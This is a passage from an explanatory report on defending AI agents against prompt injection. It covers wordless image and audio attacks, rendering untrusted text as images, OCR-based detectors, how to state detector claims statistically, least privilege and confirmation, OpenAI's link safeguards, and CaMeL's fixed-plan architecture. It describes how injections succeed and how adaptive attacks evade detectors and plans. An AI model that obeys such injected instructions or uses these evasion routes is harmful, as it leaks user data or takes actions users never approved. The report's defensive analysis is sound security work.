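Han and colleagues report that wordless attacks had an average success rate of 91.9% in getting an agent to click on the attacker's item, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier attack. They had full access to the models, all of them open and several of them old, so the 91.9% is closest to a worst case for an operator who runs an open model and is not an estimate of what a seller could do to a closed agent. The figure for the earlier attacks is low partly because Han and colleagues count only clicks that the browser performs, and those attacks could change what a model wrote without changing which element the software clicked.

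Attackers can also make small changes to audio. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports average success rates of 60% to 78% on five models for jailbreaks hidden in harmless-sounding recordings. According to *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), audio tuned against models on the researchers' own computers also controlled two commercial voice agents, with average success rates of about 52% to 98% depending on the attacker's goal.

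Those two agents appear to be hosted versions of models the researchers had attacked locally, and the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on the local models. The high rates are therefore consistent with the 2024 finding that attacks transfer best between near-identical models. A third agent shared its audio encoder with one of the local models but had a different language model, and the attack was less effective at making it produce an exact link.

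### Rendering untrusted text as an image

Models can also be less likely to follow an instruction when it is in an image. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two harmless but contradictory instructions, such as to reply with a greeting and to reply with a farewell. One was given as text and the other as words printed in an image. When the only instruction was in an image, the models nearly always followed it. When the two conflicted, they followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the image, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training, in which developers teach models to follow text instructions but mostly to describe images.

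The Pictionary defence converts all untrusted text into a picture of black letters on a white background before the model reads it. The user's request and the operator's instructions stay as text. An email assistant, for example, would receive the user's request as text and each email as a picture. Pictionary doesn't try to recognise attacks, so it has no phrase list or training set for an attacker to get around.

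Rendering reduced the success rate of fixed attacks or left it unchanged for all ten models tested. On AgentDojo, for example, the rate fell from 29.2% to 7.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 83.1% to 41.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zhang and colleagues then used two automated adaptive attackers and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task, and replayed every resulting attack on six models in AgentDojo's banking tasks. They counted a pairing of user task and attacker goal as compromised if any attack succeeded.

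| Model | Pairings compromised, untrusted content as text | Pairings compromised, same content as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The attacks that still worked when the model received them as images were readable instructions. The collection included attacks fitted directly to rendered images, attacks made for plain text, and attacks first found on other models.

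Rendering made a large difference for three of the six models. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with a set of 42 pairings. If there were 42, rendering protected one more pairing on each model, which is too few to show a benefit for models that already resist most text injections. Rendering did almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so operators would have to test it on their own model.

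Rendering can also make the agent perform worse. Success rates on programming tasks fell by 9 or 10 percentage points for two of three models when they had to read every tool output from an image, probably because one misread character can ruin a code edit. On customer-service tasks, the drop was about 1 to 2 points. Running costs rose but never more than doubled.

The protection could disappear as training changes. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions printed in images, the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 points. Developers who train agents to operate a computer by looking at the screen may unintentionally cause a similar increase.

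In a smaller test, the team converted untrusted text into speech. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on one model and from 50.5% to 15.8% on another. The team presents this as a proof of concept and doesn't recommend deploying it.

An operator who combines rendering with a text detector has to run the detector first, because rendering leaves no text to scan. Rendering does not protect the shopping agent, because the agent already receives the page as an image.

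### Reading the screenshot before the agent does

If nothing converts the screenshot to text, a text detector's recall on attacks inside product photos is zero by construction. Suppose the operator adds OCR, which turns a screenshot $x$ into text $c(x)$. The detector's verdict is then $h(c(x))$. A wordless change $\delta$ normally leaves the recognised text as it was, so

$$c(x + \delta) = c(x) \quad \text{and therefore} \quad h(c(x+\delta)) = h(c(x)).$$

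The detector gives the attacked page the same verdict as the clean one, so it can flag the attacked page only if it would also have flagged the clean page by mistake.

In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on a static set of 2,185 attacks of eight kinds. They extracted the text from each image and passed it to five text detectors, including Prompt Guard and DataSentinel. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to judge the images directly and ran their own detector, SnapGuard. The second column of the table gives the highest recall any of the five text detectors reached on each kind of attack. This overstates the recall an operator would get, because an operator would have to pick one detector.

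| Kind of attack | Best text detector after OCR | GPT-4o | SnapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the page's code | 55% | 80% | 80% |
| Pop-up windows | 8% | 84% | 70% |
| Posts by other users | 38% | 92% | 71% |
| Messages and pop-ups, browser agents | 76% | 89% | 82% |
| Messages and pop-ups, desktop agents | 78% | 93% | 81% |
| Altered product images, tested as images | 0% | 4% | 75% |
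| Altered product images, tested as screenshots | 7% | 0% | 13% |
| Pixel changes across the whole page | 1% | 0% | 53% |

The last three rows show attacks that alter pixels, and neither the text detectors nor GPT-4o caught more than 7% of them. GPT-4o did well on the attacks in the other five rows, which it could read.

Du and colleagues attribute the text detectors' failure to the lack of explicit instructions in many of the attacks. That explanation fits the pixel attacks but not the pop-ups, since GPT-4o detected 84% of them from the same images. Either OCR lost the relevant words, or the detectors received them and didn't classify them as an attack. Running the same detectors on the original text of the pop-ups would show which. The conversion also took an average of 79 seconds per image, so this version wouldn't suit a live agent.

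SnapGuard looks for evidence in both the pixels and the words. For the pixels, it measures how sharply brightness changes at each point and takes the variance of these measurements over the whole image:

$$\phi(x) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\lVert \nabla x \rVert\bigr).$$

A page full of photos, text and buttons has a high variance, while a smooth, uniform page has a low one. SnapGuard flags any image with a variance below 4,450, a threshold Du and colleagues chose so that this check would flag at most 5% of harmless images. Two harmless examples in the paper have variances of about 17,000, and two malicious ones have variances of 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard also extracts the text with a fast OCR program and searches it for commands, requests for passwords, invitations to follow links and similar cues. Like other checks based on a list of patterns, this one is weak against rewording.

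Fine-grained pixel changes would normally add variation to a page, so it is unclear why a pixel attack should make one smoother. The malicious pages in the test may have had plainer designs than the harmless ones. If so, the check would partly measure page design and would also flag a legitimate login form on a white background. Comparing the same pages before and after an attack would settle this.

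SnapGuard had an average recall of 66% and took 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o. It wrongly flagged 4% of harmless embedded images and 14% of harmless screenshots. If an agent takes ten screenshots per purchase and the errors are independent, at least one false alarm would interrupt $1 - 0.86^{10} \approx 78\%$ of harmless purchases. GPT-4o had no false alarms in the test, so an operator worried only about readable attacks might prefer it despite the delay.

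OCR output can also differ from what the agent's model perceives. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, ordinary OCR on a screenshot of a government form found only the form's own text. After SnapGuard reversed the brightness of nearly white areas, a second pass found commands that the first had missed. Normalising disguised characters also leaves a gap between the text a detector checks and what the model perceives.

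Audio has the same problem. Dingeto and colleagues tested jailbreaks hidden in recordings such as a question about the weather. A separate transcription program would probably write down only the question, so a text detector would pass it while the audio model responded to the hidden signal.

An operator can ensure that the detector and the agent's model read the same words by giving the agent only the converted text and discarding the original recording or image. An attack that contains no words could then work only by changing the converter's output, and the detector would at least receive that output. A voice assistant might work well enough from transcripts, but the shopping agent may need the photos to tell one kettle from another.

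## What a text-only defence can and cannot claim

Suppose a vendor advertises that its text detector "blocks 99% of prompt injections". A buyer can't check this without knowing what the 99% measures. It could be recall on a static test set, or the share of attacks that failed for any reason, including those the model would have ignored anyway. If it is accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector classified correctly, it means very little, because a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate when 100 messages in a million are attacks.

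### A claim that test results could support

Here is a checkable version, with invented details:

> In September 2026, version 2.3 of the detector, at its default threshold, flagged all of 300 prompt injections drawn at random from a collection of 12,000. The attacks were instructions in the text of English emails for an assistant to send data to an outside address. With the detector off, 96 of the 300 worked on the assistant, which ran on the June 2026 version of its language model. The attackers had no access to the detector and sent each attack once. None of the attacks was in the detector's training data. The detector also flagged 21 of 3,000 ordinary English emails (0.7%). The test did not cover other languages, attachments, images or audio.

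Changing any of these details can change the result.

| Detail | What can go wrong if the claim omits it |
|---|---|
| Attack classes | Munirathinam's patterns caught 97.8% of one set of injections and one in sixty of another. |
| Languages | Attackers can write in the language the detector handles worst. |
| Modalities | A text detector doesn't receive words inside a picture unless other software extracts them. |
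| Detector version and threshold | Two versions of one classifier can differ greatly, and so can two thresholds. |
| Model version | An attack that fails on one model may work on another, and suffixes fitted to one model are a weak test of a different one. |
| Attacker's knowledge | Adaptive attackers beat most of the defences that had looked nearly perfect on fixed attacks. |
| Number of tries | A low success rate for one try can become a high one for a hundred. |
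| False-positive rate | A detector that flags everything has perfect recall. |
| Date | Attackers, models and detectors all change. |

An attack success rate depends on the number of attempts, which is easy to leave out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, under automated adaptive attack in coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A buyer couldn't have worked out the 63.0% from the 4.7%, because a hundred independent attempts with a 4.7% chance each would give a rate of about 99%.

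If the full claim is too long for a brochure, a vendor could write "missed none of 300 English email injections in September 2026" and publish the remaining details in a test report.

### What a clean test shows

The detector in the example missed none of the 300 attacks, but its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the miss rate is $p$ and the $n$ attacks are independent random draws, the chance of a test without a single miss is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

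$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 300 attacks this gives 0.99%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most about 1% of the attacks in that collection. For 20 attacks the bound is 13.9%.

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to $3/n$ for large samples. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for small tests. With a sample of 20, for example, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives about 14%.

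To support a claim of at least 99% recall with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 attacks with no misses, or 473 with one. A detector that catches 297 of 300 attacks has an observed recall of 99%, but at the same confidence level its true miss rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the rule also requires independent trials. Attacks in a collection are often not independent. Suppose the 300 attacks are ten templates with thirty small variations each, and the detector treats all variations of a template alike. The test then contains only ten independent attacks, and the bound rises to about 26%. If a developer fixes every miss and reruns the same 300 attacks, the detector will catch them all, but this result gives no bound because the attacks are no longer a fresh sample.

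Even a valid bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the collection. It doesn't cover an attacker who writes in isiZulu when the collection is in English, or one who deliberately chooses a type of attack from the collection that the detector misses. Suppose the detector always misses one type, which makes up 0.5% of the collection. A random test of 300 attacks has a 22% chance of containing none of that type, since $0.995^{300} \approx 0.22$. The tester would then correctly report a miss rate below 1%, but an attacker who discovered that type would get past the detector every time.

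### What a text detector is good for

A text detector can still be worth running within those limits. A pattern list is fast, takes little compute, and lets an analyst see exactly which phrase triggered an alert, whereas a trained classifier usually gives only a score. A pattern list can also stop copied attacks. Many people may send a published working injection unchanged, and the operator can block that wording the day it is published.

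A detector that misses many attacks may still reveal an attacker. Suppose it catches 60% of attempts and an attacker needs ten attempts to find one that works. If the detector's results are independent, the chance that none of the ten raises an alarm is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000. After an alarm, investigators can use the log to see which account sent the messages, when, and how the wording changed. The argument fails if the attacker practises on a private copy of the detector and sends only the finished message, or if false alarms are so common that nobody reads the log.

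The main danger is that an operator who sees a high recall figure will give the assistant more access than it should have. If the detector seems to stop 99% of injections, the operator may think it unnecessary to restrict the assistant's tools or ask users to confirm payments. An attack that the detector misses then reaches a model that can do anything the user can.

Detectors also block legitimate work, and they do so much more often on some realistic tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow harmless instructions it finds along the way, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. An agent based on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a defence, 10% with PIGuard, and none with Protect AI's detector.

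With Prompt Guard 2, the same agent completed 60% of the tasks without an attack, but only 21% under attack. The software discarded a tool's whole output whenever the detector found an injection, and that output often contained information the agent needed. An attacker who can't control such an agent can therefore still stop it from working. Attacks also still succeeded 27% of the time with Prompt Guard 2, compared with 38% without a defence.

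### The UK cyber agency's position

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to plan for prompt injections that succeed. David C, its technical director for platforms research, set out this position in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent it by setting the structure of the command before adding the user's text. Prompt injection has no equivalent defence because language models don't separate instructions from data.

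David C tells developers to be wary of blocking known bad phrases, since attackers can reword them in infinitely many ways. His conclusion holds for phrase lists, which fail on ordinary rewording. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and recommends suppliers who can explain how they reduce the risk.

He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has special privileges and is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. He advises limiting the damage from such tricks with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may have chosen the wrong use for the technology.

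He also recommends logging. Attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so logs of failed tool calls can expose the early attempts. A text detector that flags messages without blocking them can add to those logs.

### Taking tools away

The simplest control is least privilege, which means giving an assistant only the tools and data its task requires. An assistant that can read email but not send it can't forward a password, whatever instructions a message contains. David C endorses a stricter version, in which a model that processes someone's text has only that person's privileges. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have only tools that a stranger should be able to use.

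The timing of such restrictions matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and writes the summary. It can also fetch web pages, so an injection in the email can make it send the account number to the attacker's site as part of a web address. If the software withdraws the fetching tool as the agent reads the email, the model may still attempt the request, but the software blocks it. Withdrawing the tool later leaves a gap in which the request can succeed.

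Dongol gives a machine-checked proof of a general version of this. He compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. An injection causes a leak only if it lets the attacker tell apart two values of the user's data that the attacker could not tell apart by sending anything to the reference agent. No injection can add a leak if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call.

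The proof holds however the attack is worded, but only under certain conditions. A trusted program has to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Each injection can trigger only one call, and the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. When the model follows an injection also can't depend on the secret or on whether the software refused a call. The theorem covers only leaks, not harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting a file.

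This control would stop Alice's assistant from replying to the email after reading it, if sending is one of the withdrawn tools. Dongol points out that software which refuses every call trivially satisfies his definition of security, so an operator has to measure separately whether the agent can still do its job.

### Asking the user

An operator can keep the sending tool and ask the user to approve each message, but the protection depends on what the approval covers. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but the software records only that the agent may send one message. An injection sends her private data instead, which uses up the permission, so her reply is never sent. If the approval covers the exact arguments of the call, the injected message fails unless it is identical to the reply she approved.

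Confirmation also depends on the user reading each request. A user who is asked forty times a day can get used to clicking "yes" without reading. Approval is therefore most useful for the few actions that are harmful if wrong or hard to reverse, and the request should show the recipient and the content.

### Sources, sinks and links

OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis to decide which actions need protection. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an incoming email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so the operator can focus on places where untrusted content could lead to a dangerous action. In OpenAI's example of the polite office email, the email is the source and submitting an employee's details to an outside address is the sink.

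According to OpenAI, most attacks on ChatGPT try to extract secrets from a conversation, and most of those it knows about fail because the model refuses. It built Safe Url for attacks the model doesn't refuse. Safe Url checks whether what the agent is about to transmit contains information from the conversation. If it does, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI doesn't report how often the check fails.

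Opening a link can transmit information too, because the website receives the full address and an attacker can have the agent put private data in it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a defence that compares the exact address with an index of public web pages, which a separate crawler builds without access to anyone's conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's private data, so the agent may open it automatically. For any other address, the agent has to find a different page or the user has to approve the link after seeing a warning. The article explains that a list of trusted sites wouldn't solve the problem, because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses and a strict list would cause constant warnings.

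OpenAI describes the purpose of its safeguard narrowly, as preventing an agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL. It doesn't promise that the page is truthful or free of injections. This narrow claim is a good model for other security claims because a tester can look for a counterexample.

An agent can still leak a limited amount of information through its choice among permitted addresses, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red. The post also warns that developers at OpenAI who don't know about the check may build features without it.

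### One missed injection inside CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds this kind of control into the whole agent. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program before reading any outside content. A quarantined model reads the outside content but has no tools and can only return values. An ordinary program, the interpreter, then runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

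Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a work channel and tell him about a meeting. The privileged model might write this plan, adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues:

```
messages = read_messages("general")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

If the text detector passes a message that an attacker has posted in the channel, the outcome depends on what the attacker requests in it.

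An injected instruction to forward the company's payroll file fails. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can't call a tool, and the interpreter is set up to receive an address from it. The plan has no step that opens or sends a payroll file, and nothing in the channel can add one. Untrusted content can't change which steps the program contains, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

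If the message gives a new address for Bob, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The plan is intact, but one of its values is false. To deal with this, CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Before the interpreter sends the message, it checks the tool, its arguments and their labels against a policy. A strict policy refuses to send anything to an address that came from the channel, while a milder one asks the user to confirm it. If she approves the false address, the attacker learns the time of a meeting but doesn't receive the payroll file.

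The strict policy would also stop the assistant when every message in the channel is honest, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted source. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can find such conflicts by checking the plan before it runs, and prompt the privileged model for a different plan. This saves time, but there may be no acceptable plan if the address appears only in the channel.

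Suppose instead that the user asks only for a summary of the channel, and the attacker's message falsely says that the meeting has moved to Friday. The summary may repeat the false date, and CaMeL doesn't try to prevent this. *Adaptive Evaluation* notes that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks whose only effect is misleading text. A drafted reply is also vulnerable. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that an injection could add sensitive data to the draft, or further injections aimed at the user's colleagues.

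The labels also have gaps. If a user copies an attacker's text into her own request, CaMeL treats that text as trusted. CaMeL's developers also showed that an attacker can use side channels to infer private information from the program's behaviour, such as whether it stops with an error. More generally, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that a guarantee based on tracking data holds only for the data flows it tracks.

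### What the separation costs

*Adaptive Evaluation* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the same model without it, and that no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The paper also reports that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, measured a larger overhead. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL increased the average time per AgentDojo task from 11 seconds to 165 and used more than ten times as many input tokens. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average time rose from 14 seconds to 105.

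AgentDojo suits CaMeL unusually well. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. Every task in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, requires this, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of the models tested. No attack succeeded either, but that isn't evidence of a useful defence, because the same would be true of an agent that did nothing. Li and colleagues designed their tasks to be difficult for fixed plans, and most real work probably falls somewhere between the two benchmarks.

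More recent results suggest that CaMeL reduces task success less when the underlying model is better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, using a language model to judge whether the agents had succeeded. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Even a 13-point drop is large for an office assistant, though it may be acceptable for an agent that can move money.

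In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the plan in advance for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Such agents seem to need constant replanning because they don't know what the next screen will contain. To avoid this, a privileged model writes a program with branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. A quarantined vision model looks at each screenshot and answers the questions that determine which branch to take. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

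Foerster and colleagues say that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, and they counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. The rate was 28% on the first attempt. An operator could reach 57% only with a reliable way to pick the successful attempt. The design used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

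There is still little evidence on adaptive attacks against such systems. *Adaptive Evaluation* retested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. On a small open model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to mislead the rule-writing model did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. The researchers, who sell security tools, used a single handwritten attack template and say that a stronger attack might succeed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated adaptive attacker and found that fixed benchmarks often overstate protection. Some designs that restrict actions still helped, and vague user requests were the most vulnerable.

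### Other languages, images and jailbreaks

A fixed plan protects against injections in any language for the same reason that it protects against unfamiliar wording. Let $\pi$ be the plan and $x$ the untrusted content. If the privileged model writes $\pi$ before anything reads $x$, then

$$\text{calls}(\pi, x) \subseteq \text{calls}(\pi) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where the left side is the set of tools the agent actually calls and the right side is the set of tools named in the plan. The statement holds whether $x$ is an English email, an isiZulu email or a recording, provided the interpreter works correctly and the quarantined model has no tools. A detector's developer can only estimate a miss rate for a particular collection of attacks. CaMeL's developer can make a claim about all content, although it is a claim about tool calls and not about whether their arguments are correct.

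Arguments are less well protected when an agent works from images. An email tool has a recipient field, so a policy can require a trusted recipient. A screen-reading agent outputs a click at certain coordinates, and that click might open a help page or buy something. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's policies on arguments. They found that an attacker who deceives the vision model can steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, and that the extra checks they tried didn't reliably prevent this. The attacker is limited to actions already in the plan, but these may include a purchase if the task is shopping.

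Language-independent controls can still have parts that depend on text. If a language model classifies emails as urgent, or summarises an action for the user to approve, an attacker can try to influence the classification or summary by writing in whatever language the model handles worst. The check on the final action should use the actual recipient and amount, which ordinary software can read without interpreting the message.

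These defences do little against a jailbreak whose harm is the answer itself. Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to write instructions for making a weapon. CaMeL treats the user as trusted, so its plan would serve the harmful request. There may be no tool call to refuse, and a request for confirmation would go to the attacker. Least privilege still limits what a jailbroken agent can do with its tools, but it can't remove knowledge the model already has. For these requests the operator still depends on the model's refusals and on detectors that examine the prompt or the answer, and on how well these work in each language and modality the product accepts.
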